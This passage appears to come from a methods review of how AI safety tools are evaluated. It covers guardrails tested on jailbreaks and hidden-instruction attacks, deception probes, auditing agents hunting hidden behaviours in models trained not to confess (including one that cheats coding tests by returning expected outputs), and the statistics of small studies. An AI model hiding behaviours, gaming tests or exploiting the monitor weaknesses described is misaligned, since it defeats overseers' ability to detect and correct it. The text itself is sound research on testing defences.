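The general synthetic prompts caused fewer failures than the human ones in seven of the eight comparisons. The detailed synthetic prompts caused more in all eight, though by only half a percentage point in one. Someone who asks a model for a few hundred unsafe requests without further guidance is therefore likely to get an easy test.

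The evidence for the detailed prompts has some weaknesses. Rashid and colleagues designed the method to produce failures, and they used a single model as judge. Human reviewers found errors in 60 of 700 sampled judgments, or 8.6%, which is higher than several of the failure rates being compared. The significance tests also pooled the replies of all four chatbots, so each prompt appears four times. If the four replies to a prompt always succeeded or failed together, the design effect would be 4 and the test statistics would halve. The p-value for the advantage of the most detailed topic list over a shorter one in medical advice would then rise from the reported 0.0027 to about 0.08. The real correction is probably smaller, since the chatbots' failure rates differ.

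The study also tested three guard models, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. One of them let through 13.7% of the human self-harm prompts and 56.4% of the detailed synthetic ones. Rashid and colleagues treat this as a serious deficiency, but the 56.4% can't be read as a miss rate because no label shows which prompts are really unsafe. Their human reviewers checked only that the prompts were about self-harm, and some prompts were written from the point of view of researchers or healthcare professionals. A guard model may be right to accept a nurse's question about the severity of an injury.

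### Who writes the cases and what they know about the tool

A developer who writes cases for her own tool knows what it is built to detect, which can bias her choice of cases even if she intends no favouritism. If her monitor tracks file deletions, deletions will come to mind first when she needs thirty violations, and she may never think of an agent that corrupts a backup by overwriting part of it. She is also likely to rate her own work generously. OpenAI's contractors, who compared critiques of the bugs they had inserted, typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. For the final evaluation, OpenAI made sure that nobody rated a critique they had written.

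Knowing the tool has the opposite effect when the writer is trying to defeat it. OpenAI required that the critic miss each bug at least once in three attempts. A bug that the critic catches with probability p on each attempt meets this requirement with probability 1 − p³. Suppose p is 0.9 for half the bugs that contractors draft and 0.5 for the other half, so that the critic catches 70% of the drafts on average. About 27% of the easy bugs and 88% of the hard ones pass, and the critic's average catch rate on the bugs that pass is 59%.

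That makes the test harder for this critic, which can distort a comparison. Suppose a second critic also catches 70% of the drafts, but its successes are unrelated to the first critic's. It would still catch 70% of the bugs that pass, so it would appear to lead by 11 points without being any better. OpenAI's contractors checked many of their bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT, so the inserted set may have put each model at some disadvantage. It would be fairer to check drafts against both tools being compared, or against neither.

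The severity of a violation is a poor guide to how easy it is to catch. An advanced disease usually leaves clearer signs. But in code, one changed character can open a serious security hole. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were both more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find. For a safety test, the relevant question is how much evidence of the violation appears in the material the tool reads. An agent that openly announces it is copying a password is easy to catch, even if it does little damage.

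The harmless cases can inflate a score even if the violations are realistic. Both of OpenAI's main test sets consisted entirely of code with known bugs, so they couldn't be used to measure how often CriticGPT reports bugs in faultless code. The detector built by He and colleagues looked precise until they added ordinary clean code in realistic amounts. Testing a monitor on a few dozen harmless records of an agent's routine work would likewise hide its tendency to raise false alarms. Harmless cases like Sadon and colleagues' safe twins would be more likely to reveal it, especially if somebody other than the monitor's developer wrote them.

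## Guardrails, lie detectors and auditing tools measured outside their own tests

Several studies have tested safety tools on cases that the tools' developers did not write. The scores usually fell, sometimes by more than half. But the low scores often come from small sets of cases too, some written by people who expected the tools to fail, so they need as much checking as the high scores.

### A guardrail on 145 new prompts

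Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections of harmless conversations, blunt harmful requests and "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Young wrote the other 145, many of which put a questionable request in a plausible business or research setting.

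Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score. It classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones (49 of 145). The 95% intervals are about 89% to 92% and 27% to 42%, so chance can't explain the gap. The new prompts fall into nine groups of similar requests, the largest with 47. An assumed intraclass correlation of 0.2 within groups would give a design effect of 5.9 and widen the interval for the new prompts to about 18% to 54%, still far below 91%.

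Both percentages are accuracies, so they count harmless prompts allowed as well as harmful prompts flagged. Harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 published prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 32 points, even though it treated every prompt the same way. The detection rates below follow from Young's other figures and are ranges because the results for the ten harmless new prompts are unknown.

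| Guardrail | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |
| Allow everything | 38.5% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

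Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about nine in ten of the published ones but only about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 caught roughly the same share of both, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the new set having fewer harmless prompts. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how small the gap is between their accuracy on published and new prompts. That would favour Granite Guardian 3.2, even though it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and classified only two thirds of the harmless ones correctly.

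Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard's drop, if its training data included the published prompts or close copies of them. Young suspects this but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, because a request in a business setting is less obvious than a blunt one. Across all ten guardrails, error rates were 9% to 28% on the blunt requests of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, but 57% on jailbreaks that people had shared in 2022 and 2023. Both sets were public, so publication alone doesn't make a prompt easy. Because Young's prompts are both new and subtle, newly written blunt requests would help to separate the two explanations. A lower score on these than on published blunt requests would point to contamination rather than difficulty.

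A different definition of harm could also lower the score. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but each guardrail's developers trained it on their own list of forbidden content, which may not cover some of these prompts. For example, a guardrail could reasonably allow one prompt in the paper, a general question about which defences work against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information). Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

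### DeAction on two labels and on three

A change of labels alone can greatly lower a guardrail's measured accuracy. DeAction is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and it checks each action before the agent carries it out. Its developers report 84% accuracy on MisActBench, the benchmark they released with it. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) ran it with the same underlying model on 324 actions that people had labeled and measured 58% accuracy, with an interval of about 53% to 63%. It flagged only 21% of the 128 unsafe actions.

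MisActBench labels actions as aligned or misaligned, whereas OSGuard labels them as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If a user asks an agent to rename a folder, opening the weather forecast is unrelated and deleting the folder is unsafe. A guardrail should block both actions, so one that labels the deletion "unrelated" would still prevent it, even though OSGuard would score the label as wrong.

The published precision and recall figures imply that DeAction labeled about 126 actions as allowed, 73 of them correctly. It would have blocked about 191 of the 244 actions that should have been blocked (78%) and allowed 73 of the 80 good ones. Its accuracy on the choice between allowing and blocking alone is about 81%. Most of the 26-point drop therefore comes from the extra label, and the rest is small enough to be chance.

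### Llama Guard 3 on instructions without their context

A test can also leave out information that a tool needs. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail for harmful content, on two sets of cases. On a curated set of 60 agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless actions. On cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails, it flagged 54% of 35 hidden instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of 97 ordinary user requests.

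The curated percentages are consistent with 23 of 27 violations, which gives an interval of 68% to 94%. The interval for the hidden instructions is 38% to 70%. The second rate is 31 points lower, but the data are compatible with a drop of about 8 to 49 points. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Ray's explanation is that skill at spotting harmful content only partly carries over to spotting actions an agent has no permission to take. The test also presented each AgentDojo instruction without its source. The same instruction to send a payment can be legitimate if the user gave it but a violation if it was hidden in an email.

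In another experiment, Ray showed models the same action in two contexts, one where the instruction came from the user and one where it came from untrusted material. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 15 and gave equal ratings in the other 108. The experiment did not include Llama Guard 3, so it is unknown how much the context would have helped that model.

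Including Young's results, Llama Guard 3's detection rate was about 22%, 54% and 85% on three test sets. The 22% result came with a lower false-alarm rate, about 3%, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in detection.

### How a lie detector learns from two instructions

A lie detector for language models is often a simple classifier, called a probe, that reads a model's internal activity. Each layer of the model turns every word of a text into a long list of numbers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain a common way to train a probe on these numbers. A researcher feeds the model the same factual statement twice, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe then learns to tell which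 instruction came first:

P(deceptive instruction) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, averaged over the words of the statement; w is a list of weights; b is a constant; and σ again gives a probability. The researcher leaves out the end of the statement so that the probe can't just detect whether it is true. She then applies the same weights to new answers and counts a high score as a sign of deception. The probe has therefore learned from a contrast the researcher set up, and its training included no lies that the model told unprompted.

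Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the words they averaged over. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the layer for 2.7%. On a second, larger model, the shares were 71.0% and 5.8%. These shares depend on the options tested, which included 57 pairs of instructions but only three layers.

With the default instructions, the probe's AUROC (here, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer) ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten sets of lies and averaged 0.689. Probes trained on part of the same set they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. In one scenario from the default probe's lowest-scoring set, the model plays a company spokesperson told to play down a product's faults. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive.

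Choosing the best instructions separately for each set raised the average to 0.797. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose them after seeing the results. When the team chose the best instructions using half of each set and tested them on the other half, the same instructions ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the gain is real.

### The same recipe at layers 20 and 40

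When researchers try a wider range of layers, the choice of layer can greatly affect a probe's performance. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests have shown that it knows. A probe that read layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on these lies. A probe made the same way at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.109, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

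The 0.936 is slightly higher than the 0.916 scored by a rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any internal activity. The rule works because 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing something, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. When Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, the layer-40 probe scored 0.779.

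The probe also caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests, so its true detection rate could be at most about 3%. An AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. A detector can score lies higher than the honest answers in the same test and still miss every lie, because a threshold set on ordinary answers can be higher than all of those scores.

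Probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. The team also set a separate threshold for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers. At these thresholds, all six detectors in the comparison caught fewer than half of the lies on each of the four models.

Results on other lies are mixed. The layer-40 probe scored 0.971 on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers released by the UK AI Security Institute. Llama gave these responses under instructions not used in the rest of the study. Al Zami and colleagues also ran detectors on eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, which included models trained to lie. A standard probe averaged 0.784 and would have placed fifth among 30 entries. The team's own detector averaged 0.657 and would have placed 16th.

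Lie detectors, like guardrails, can score low because of problems with the labels. Al Zami and colleagues describe work by Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that many models trained to lie do not hold the belief they are supposed to deny, so a detector that doesn't flag their answers as lies may be right. Cooney and colleagues then built lying models whose beliefs they had verified. Detectors that use internal activity still did much worse on these, while a language model that read the models' written reasoning did well.

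### Guardrails inside a running agent

A guardrail that judges isolated actions well may still do little to stop an agent from causing harm. The strongest guardrail that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested, Gemini 3 Pro with a suitable prompt, classified 79.9% of the 324 actions correctly. They also had an agent carry out 45 ordinary computer tasks, each with an added hazard. In one, the user asks for a spreadsheet as a CSV file, and the agent might overwrite an existing file that has the default name.

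Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guardrail stopped the other two. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that would have been safe. It therefore prevented 2 of 17 unsafe outcomes, or 12%, with an interval of about 1% to 36%. Only two tasks changed on this measure, so an exact paired test gives p = 0.5.

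The mix of actions partly explains the contrast. Only 58 of the 324 actions came from tasks with added hazards, and the guardrail classified half of those correctly. Many of the others were easier, which raised its overall score, much as severe cases raise a diagnostic test's measured accuracy in spectrum bias.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray put guardrails inside an agent working on AgentDojo tasks, with 949 runs per condition. A guardrail using a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, this guardrail prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was used, because the blocked agent took a different course.

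The two models' scores on isolated instructions also poorly predicted how well they stopped attacks inside an agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.92 and the 3-billion-parameter model had 0.73, though these figures are based on only nine hidden instructions. Inside the agent, even at the setting that blocked the most, Gemma reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped all 12, but it blocked 91% of tool calls. The number of attacks stopped depended more on how much each guardrail blocked than on how well it ranked the instructions.

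### Auditing tools in the hands of an agent

Auditing tools produce clues that an investigator still has to interpret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help an AI investigator. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any guess correct. The team repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

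| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Sampling tools that it operated itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same kinds of tools, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The sampling tools get text from a model in unusual ways, such as making it continue a passage outside the chat format or write the user's next message. Honesty steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers.

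Each success rate is based on 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the runs were independent. But runs on the same behaviour tend to give the same result. With chat alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64. If all 16 runs on each model gave the same result, the confidence interval around 35.5% would be about 24% to 49%. Comparisons between tools are more precise than that because every tool was tested on the same models, but they still cover only 14 behaviours.

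The team had developed the tools with two quicker tests that didn't involve an investigating agent. In one, a language model saw a tool's output and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't help the investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and explore three explanations for it.

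One is that the investigator made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue a passage of text, it never did so. The version with a helper model reliably brought out certain behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. Without the helper, the investigator found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Another explanation is that noisy output distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigators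 followed these false leads.

The last explanation is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the expected test results. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into nameable patterns found a pattern related to the input and output formats of programming contests. Someone who knew the secret would see the connection at once, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

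How the team had trained a model also affected which tools helped. Text continuation with a helper model raised the success rate above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat.

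To check their test models, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, traced one fault to an error in the training data, then retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. They note that narrow training may leave traces that make these models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose naturally. All the main results come from a single investigator agent, and they expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

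## Small studies that were repeated with more runs

A tool's measured advantage can also shrink when a larger study repeats the comparison on the same kind of cases. Much of this happens because a small study reaches significance only if it observes a large difference, so the small studies that people publish and remember tend to be those in which luck made the difference look larger.

### A true gain of 10 points, tested on 30 cases

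Suppose a company's current monitor catches 70% of violations and a new one really catches 80%. A developer tries each monitor on 30 cases of its own. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the gain she observes and the true gain, is:

SE = √(0.7 × 0.3/30 + 0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.111, or 11.1 points

By the usual normal approximation, the gain is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 21.8 points. That is about seven extra catches out of 30, while the true gain is three. (By Fisher's exact test, seven extra catches are not always enough. 28 catches against 21 gives p = 0.042, but 27 against 20 gives p = 0.057.) If the developer measured the true gain exactly, with 24 catches against 21, her result would not be significant. Any significant gain found in a study of this size is more than twice the true gain.

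About 15% of such studies would reach significance, and the average estimated difference among those would be 27 points. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average significant estimate divided by the true effect, which is 2.7 here. They also define the sign error as the probability that a significant estimate points the wrong way. Here it is 1.4%, so the new monitor would look worse in about one significant study in 70. The table shows how these figures change with more cases.

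| Cases per tool | Smallest significant gain | Power | Average significant difference | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.8 points | 15% | 27 points | 2.7 |
| 60 | 15.4 points | 25% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| 100 | 11.9 points | 38% | 16 points | 1.6 |
| 300 | 6.9 points | 81% | 11 points | 1.1 |

Nobody in this example has made a mistake. If the developer ran the 30-case study many times and averaged every result, she would get 10 points. The bias appears only when somebody picks out the significant results, whether a journal editor, a reader or a developer deciding which of her tools to write about.

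### How the exaggeration depends on power

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved a pattern that earlier researchers had seen only in simulations. They assume an estimate that is unbiased and normally distributed with a known standard error. The exaggeration ratio then depends only on s, the true effect divided by its standard error:

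exaggeration ratio = 1 + [φ(1.96 − s) + φ(1.96 + s) − 2s(1 − Φ(1.96 + s))] / (s × power)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. In the 30-case example, s is 0.90 and the formula gives 1 + 0.230/(0.90 × 0.147), or 2.7. The proof shows that the ratio always falls as s rises, and since power rises with s, higher power always means less exaggeration.

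Van Zwet and Cator show that when power is 50% or less, the 95% confidence intervals from significant studies contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the example, they would contain it only about 82% of the time.

According to Gelman and Carlin, a statistically significant estimate from a study with 80% power is on average 1.12 times the true effect. They consider exaggeration a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs a problem when it falls below 10%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) recounts one of their examples, in which power is 6% and a significant estimate is on average 9.7 times the true effect and has the wrong sign 24% of the time.

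A large number of participants doesn't guarantee high power. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). But research on other influences on the sex ratio had usually found shifts of about one percentage point, and a difference had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant in this survey. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result would be 25 times too large on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

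The main weakness of these calculations is that they need a guess at the true effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that a sceptic can dismiss any result by assuming a tiny effect. It recommends instead reporting the smallest effect that could have reached significance, such as the 21.8 points above, because a reader can compare that with the published estimate without knowing the true effect.

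Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking the estimate instead. If the gains of comparable tools vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, the shrunken estimate is the observed gain multiplied by τ²/(τ² + SE²). With a τ of 10 points, the 30-case study's observed gain of 27 points shrinks to about 12. The accuracy of the correction depends on the value chosen for τ, and developers of safety tools have little published evidence to guide that choice.

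Results from psychology suggest that exaggerated effect sizes are common. Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, cite a large replication project in which the average effect fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the repeats. In a second project, repeats found about half the original effect on average. Altoè and colleagues attribute part of the drop to selecting significant results from small studies.

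Earlier tests of language models had the same weakness. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how large an improvement various benchmarks could reliably detect. On MRPC, a 1,725-item test of whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, an improvement had to be 1.62 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Papers claiming a new record on MRPC had improved on their baselines by an average of only 0.63 points.

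### Five disagreements among 303 planted defects

A small study can also fail to settle a question because the tools it compares almost always agree. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, used mutation testing, in which a program plants small defects in working code and counts how many a set of software tests detects. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first tests. A critic model then received the defects those tests missed and wrote more tests to catch them. Otterson compared two critics, Claude Sonnet 5 itself and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

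The first experiment gave usable results for both critics on four pieces of code with 303 planted defects. The two versions agreed on 298 of the defects. The other five are discordant pairs, defects that one version caught and the other missed, and GPT's version caught all five. The exact paired test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, gives:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

Otterson had decided in advance to require p < 0.05. The experiment included more than 300 defects but could not have met that requirement, because it had only five discordant pairs, and no result with five discordant pairs can give a two-sided p-value that low.

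| Discordant pairs | Smallest two-sided p | Most even split with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | none |
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 to 0 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 9 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 to 5 |

The defects were too easy to catch to reveal a difference between the critics. On three of the four pieces of code, both critics caught every defect or all but one. All five disagreements came from the fourth piece, a module called graph-guard, so even a sixth there would have been little evidence about other code. Otterson describes the result as "no effect detectable at this design's power", not as evidence that the critics are equally good.

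### The repeat with shared starting tests

In the first experiment, Claude wrote a new set of starting tests for each critic. Before any critic had worked on them, five sets for one module, packaging, caught between 29 and 45 of its 69 defects. A critic could therefore look better just because it started from better tests.

Otterson publicly registered the second experiment in advance, and both critics started from identical tests. Claude wrote five starting sets of tests for each of the four modules, which made 20 paired comparisons. GPT caught a larger share of the remaining defects than the other critic, by 0.178 on average (95% bootstrap interval 0.039 to 0.347).

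| Module | Average gap in GPT's favour | Comparisons with any gap |
|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 0.440 | 5 of 5 |
| packaging | 0.195 | 1 of 5 |
| rag-guard | 0.067 | 2 of 5 |
| idna | 0.011 | 2 of 5 |

The whole gap for packaging comes from one comparison, in which Claude got no credit because its first reply broke a formatting rule and its second hit a limit of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments models write in). GPT caught 39 of the 40 remaining defects. Leaving out this comparison lowers the average gap to 0.129. Otterson deliberately counts such failures because a user would experience them too, but they are weak evidence of which model is better at finding defects.

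Otterson does not claim that the larger sample revealed an effect the smaller one had missed, because three things changed at once. The critics shared their starting tests, each module had five comparisons instead of one, and spending on the runs that counted rose 3.6-fold. The design can't separate the effects of these changes.

The second experiment also used a different outcome measure. GPT's lead changed little when both experiments were measured by the share of all the defects present at the start. It averaged 5.7 percentage points across the four modules in the first experiment and was 8.3 points in the second, or 5.5 without the comparison in which Claude's replies failed.

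The interval above zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. Otterson calculated it by repeatedly resampling the four module averages. All four are positive, so no resample could have averaged zero or less. If the critics were equally good and each module were equally likely to favour either, all four modules would favour the same one one time in eight (p = 0.125). Otterson warns that intervals based on four modules are unreliable, calls the comparison a pilot and gives no verdict. The repeat does show that GPT's advantage on graph-guard was not due to luck in a single comparison, since it appeared in all five.

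### Three topics and forty-four

Another experiment shows how badly a few seeds can misrepresent the variation between runs. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save their answers as notes and consult them later. Each run began with ten notes on an invented fact, nine of them false in the main version. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight notes chosen at random, answered a question and saved its answer as a new note. Chen and colleagues call a run captured if most of its notes are false at the end.

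The team first ran five models with three seeds each. In this experiment, a seed starts the random number generator and also selects the topic and the false value, so three seeds mean three topics. When they later ran the same set-up on 44 new seeds, the capture rates changed a great deal.

| Model | Captured, first 3 seeds | Captured, 44 new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0% | 68% |
| granite-4.1-8b | 33% | 70% |
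| phi-4 | 33% | 73% |
| ministral-8b | 67% | 82% |
| qwen3-8b | 100% | 100% |

With more runs, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 100 percentage points to 32, for reasons unrelated to statistical significance. Three runs can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the exact 95% confidence interval for no captures in three runs reaches 71%.

In a related experiment that gave the agents some verified answers, differences between seed topics accounted for 2.0% of the variance with three topics and 68.8% with nine. The first three topics had happened to behave alike. Across all nine, all five models ended with mostly false notes on four topics and mostly true notes on the other five. The team calculated a design effect of 3.75, which means the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent ones. Adding models to the same few topics would have helped very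 little.

One of the paper's claims did not hold in the larger sample. With three seeds, the models that copied false notes more often in the first few steps also had higher capture rates, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. With 44 seeds, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.80 and none was significant. The models' copying rates over the first three steps had differed by up to 33 points on three topics but by only 6 points on 44, which left little difference by which to rank the models.

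A small sample can also obscure a real pattern, and another claim became stronger with more runs. Chen and colleagues had measured how each model's chance of giving a false answer depends on the number of false notes it reads, and used this to predict which models would be captured most often. When they repeated both the measurement and the runs on 44 seeds, the rank correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.82 to 1.00. The p-value was 0.017, the smallest possible with five models, because only 2 of their 120 possible orderings match or exactly reverse the prediction.

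### Why the paired comparisons held up better

Chen and colleagues also tested ways of keeping the notes accurate. In one experiment, agents received the same number of verified answers early in the run, late in the run or spread evenly across it. Early answers worked best with three seeds, and the three schedules ranked the same with 44.

This comparison was paired because every schedule used the same topics. Suppose 20% of notes on an easy topic end up false with early answers and 40% with late ones, while on a hard topic the figures are 70% and 90%. The topics differ by 50 points, but the benefit of early answers is 20 points on both. Subtracting one schedule's result from the other's removes the effect that the topic has on both. At 44 seeds, the design effect was about 3.6 for the average result of a single schedule and 1.1 to 1.5 for the difference between two schedules.

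Pairing preserved the direction of the result better than its size. The team measured the final share of false notes as a fraction of the highest possible share. With 45 verified answers per run, the gap between the late and early schedules on this measure fell from 0.295 with three seeds to 0.186 with 44 seeds. The gap also shrank with more seeds at both of the larger numbers of verified answers that the team retested.

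Pairing also doesn't remove the limit that a tiny sample puts on p-values. If the same schedule does better on all three topics, a test that counts each topic once gives p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. Chen and colleagues reported no p-values for their three-seed tests of interventions for this reason. They later checked each of their eight criteria for those tests seed by seed and downgraded one that had passed on two seeds and failed on the third.

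### Why a pilot's effect should not set the size of the next study

After a promising pilot, developers often use the observed effect to calculate how many cases the next study needs. For 80% power to detect a gain from detection rate p₁ to p₂, the usual approximation is:

n per tool = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For the true rates of 70% and 80%, this gives about 290 cases per tool. But suppose the 30-case pilot was lucky, with 28 catches against 20. The observed rates of 93% and 67% would then give just 32 cases per tool. With that many cases, a study has about a 15% chance of detecting the real improvement, no better than the pilot. The result will probably not be significant, and people may conclude that the tool has stopped working.

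In about one in five such pilots, the new monitor would by chance catch no more violations than the old one, and the developer might make the opposite mistake of abandoning a real improvement. In *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006), Kraemer and colleagues describe these two mistakes as the most likely outcomes of relying on pilots in clinical research, where researchers abort studies worth performing or run studies that are too small.

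Tanboga gives a medical example. An early trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, so researchers decide that 500 patients will be enough for the next trial. The drug actually cuts the rate by only 8%, and the next trial finds no significant benefit. The first result appears not to have replicated, even though the drug works.

*Pilot Studies*, a guide from NCCIH, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, lists estimating effect sizes for power calculations among the most common misuses of pilots. A pilot can still show whether the test runs properly, and Kraemer and colleagues stress that there are many excellent reasons to do one. For a monitor, these might include checking whether two people agree on the labels and how often the two tools disagree.

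The size of the next study should depend on the smallest difference worth acting on. A company might decide to replace its monitor only if the new one catches at least 10 percentage points more violations. It bases that threshold on the cost of switching and the harm done by missed violations, so luck in the pilot can't inflate it. Boston University's *Design considerations for pilot studies in clinical and translational research* (2018) repeats Kraemer's advice to use only the control group's results from the pilot and add a meaningful improvement to them. Here, that means adding 10 points to the old monitor's 70%.

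The old monitor's 70% catch rate is also uncertain. If it caught 21 of 30 violations in the pilot, the exact 95% confidence interval is 51% to 85%, and the required number of cases could be from about 140 to 380. Even the lower number is more than four times the 32 cases estimated from the lucky pilot.

Gelman and Carlin object that a study planned around the smallest important difference can still be too small, because the true difference may be smaller. If the new monitor really gained only 4 points, 290 cases per tool would give about 19% power, and any significant measured gain would be at least 7 points. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* replies that researchers don't need to detect effects too small to matter. That is a good answer for a company deciding whether to switch, since it would lose little by missing a 4-point gain. But anyone who reads only about the significant results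 would still overestimate the gain, so the developer should publish the estimate and its interval whatever the p-value.

### Large effects that selection does not explain

Selecting significant results inflates the estimated effect when the true effect is modest compared with the noise. This selection can't explain the Cohen's d values of around 10 that de Curtò and de Zarzà reported for their simulated governance layer. With five runs per regime, a result is significant on a standard t-test if d is at least about 1.5, and most results that pass that threshold by luck are only slightly above it. If the true d were 1, fewer than one study in 100,000 would get a d as large as the reported 10.7. That value came from the simulator's equations and the tiny spread between its seeds.

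Selection also cannot explain the difference in the 30-case pilot, where a monitor caught 29 planted violations and a keyword search caught 3. Because the pilot's power is almost 1, its exaggeration ratio is also almost 1, and a repeat with 300 cases written in the same way would probably find nearly the same difference.

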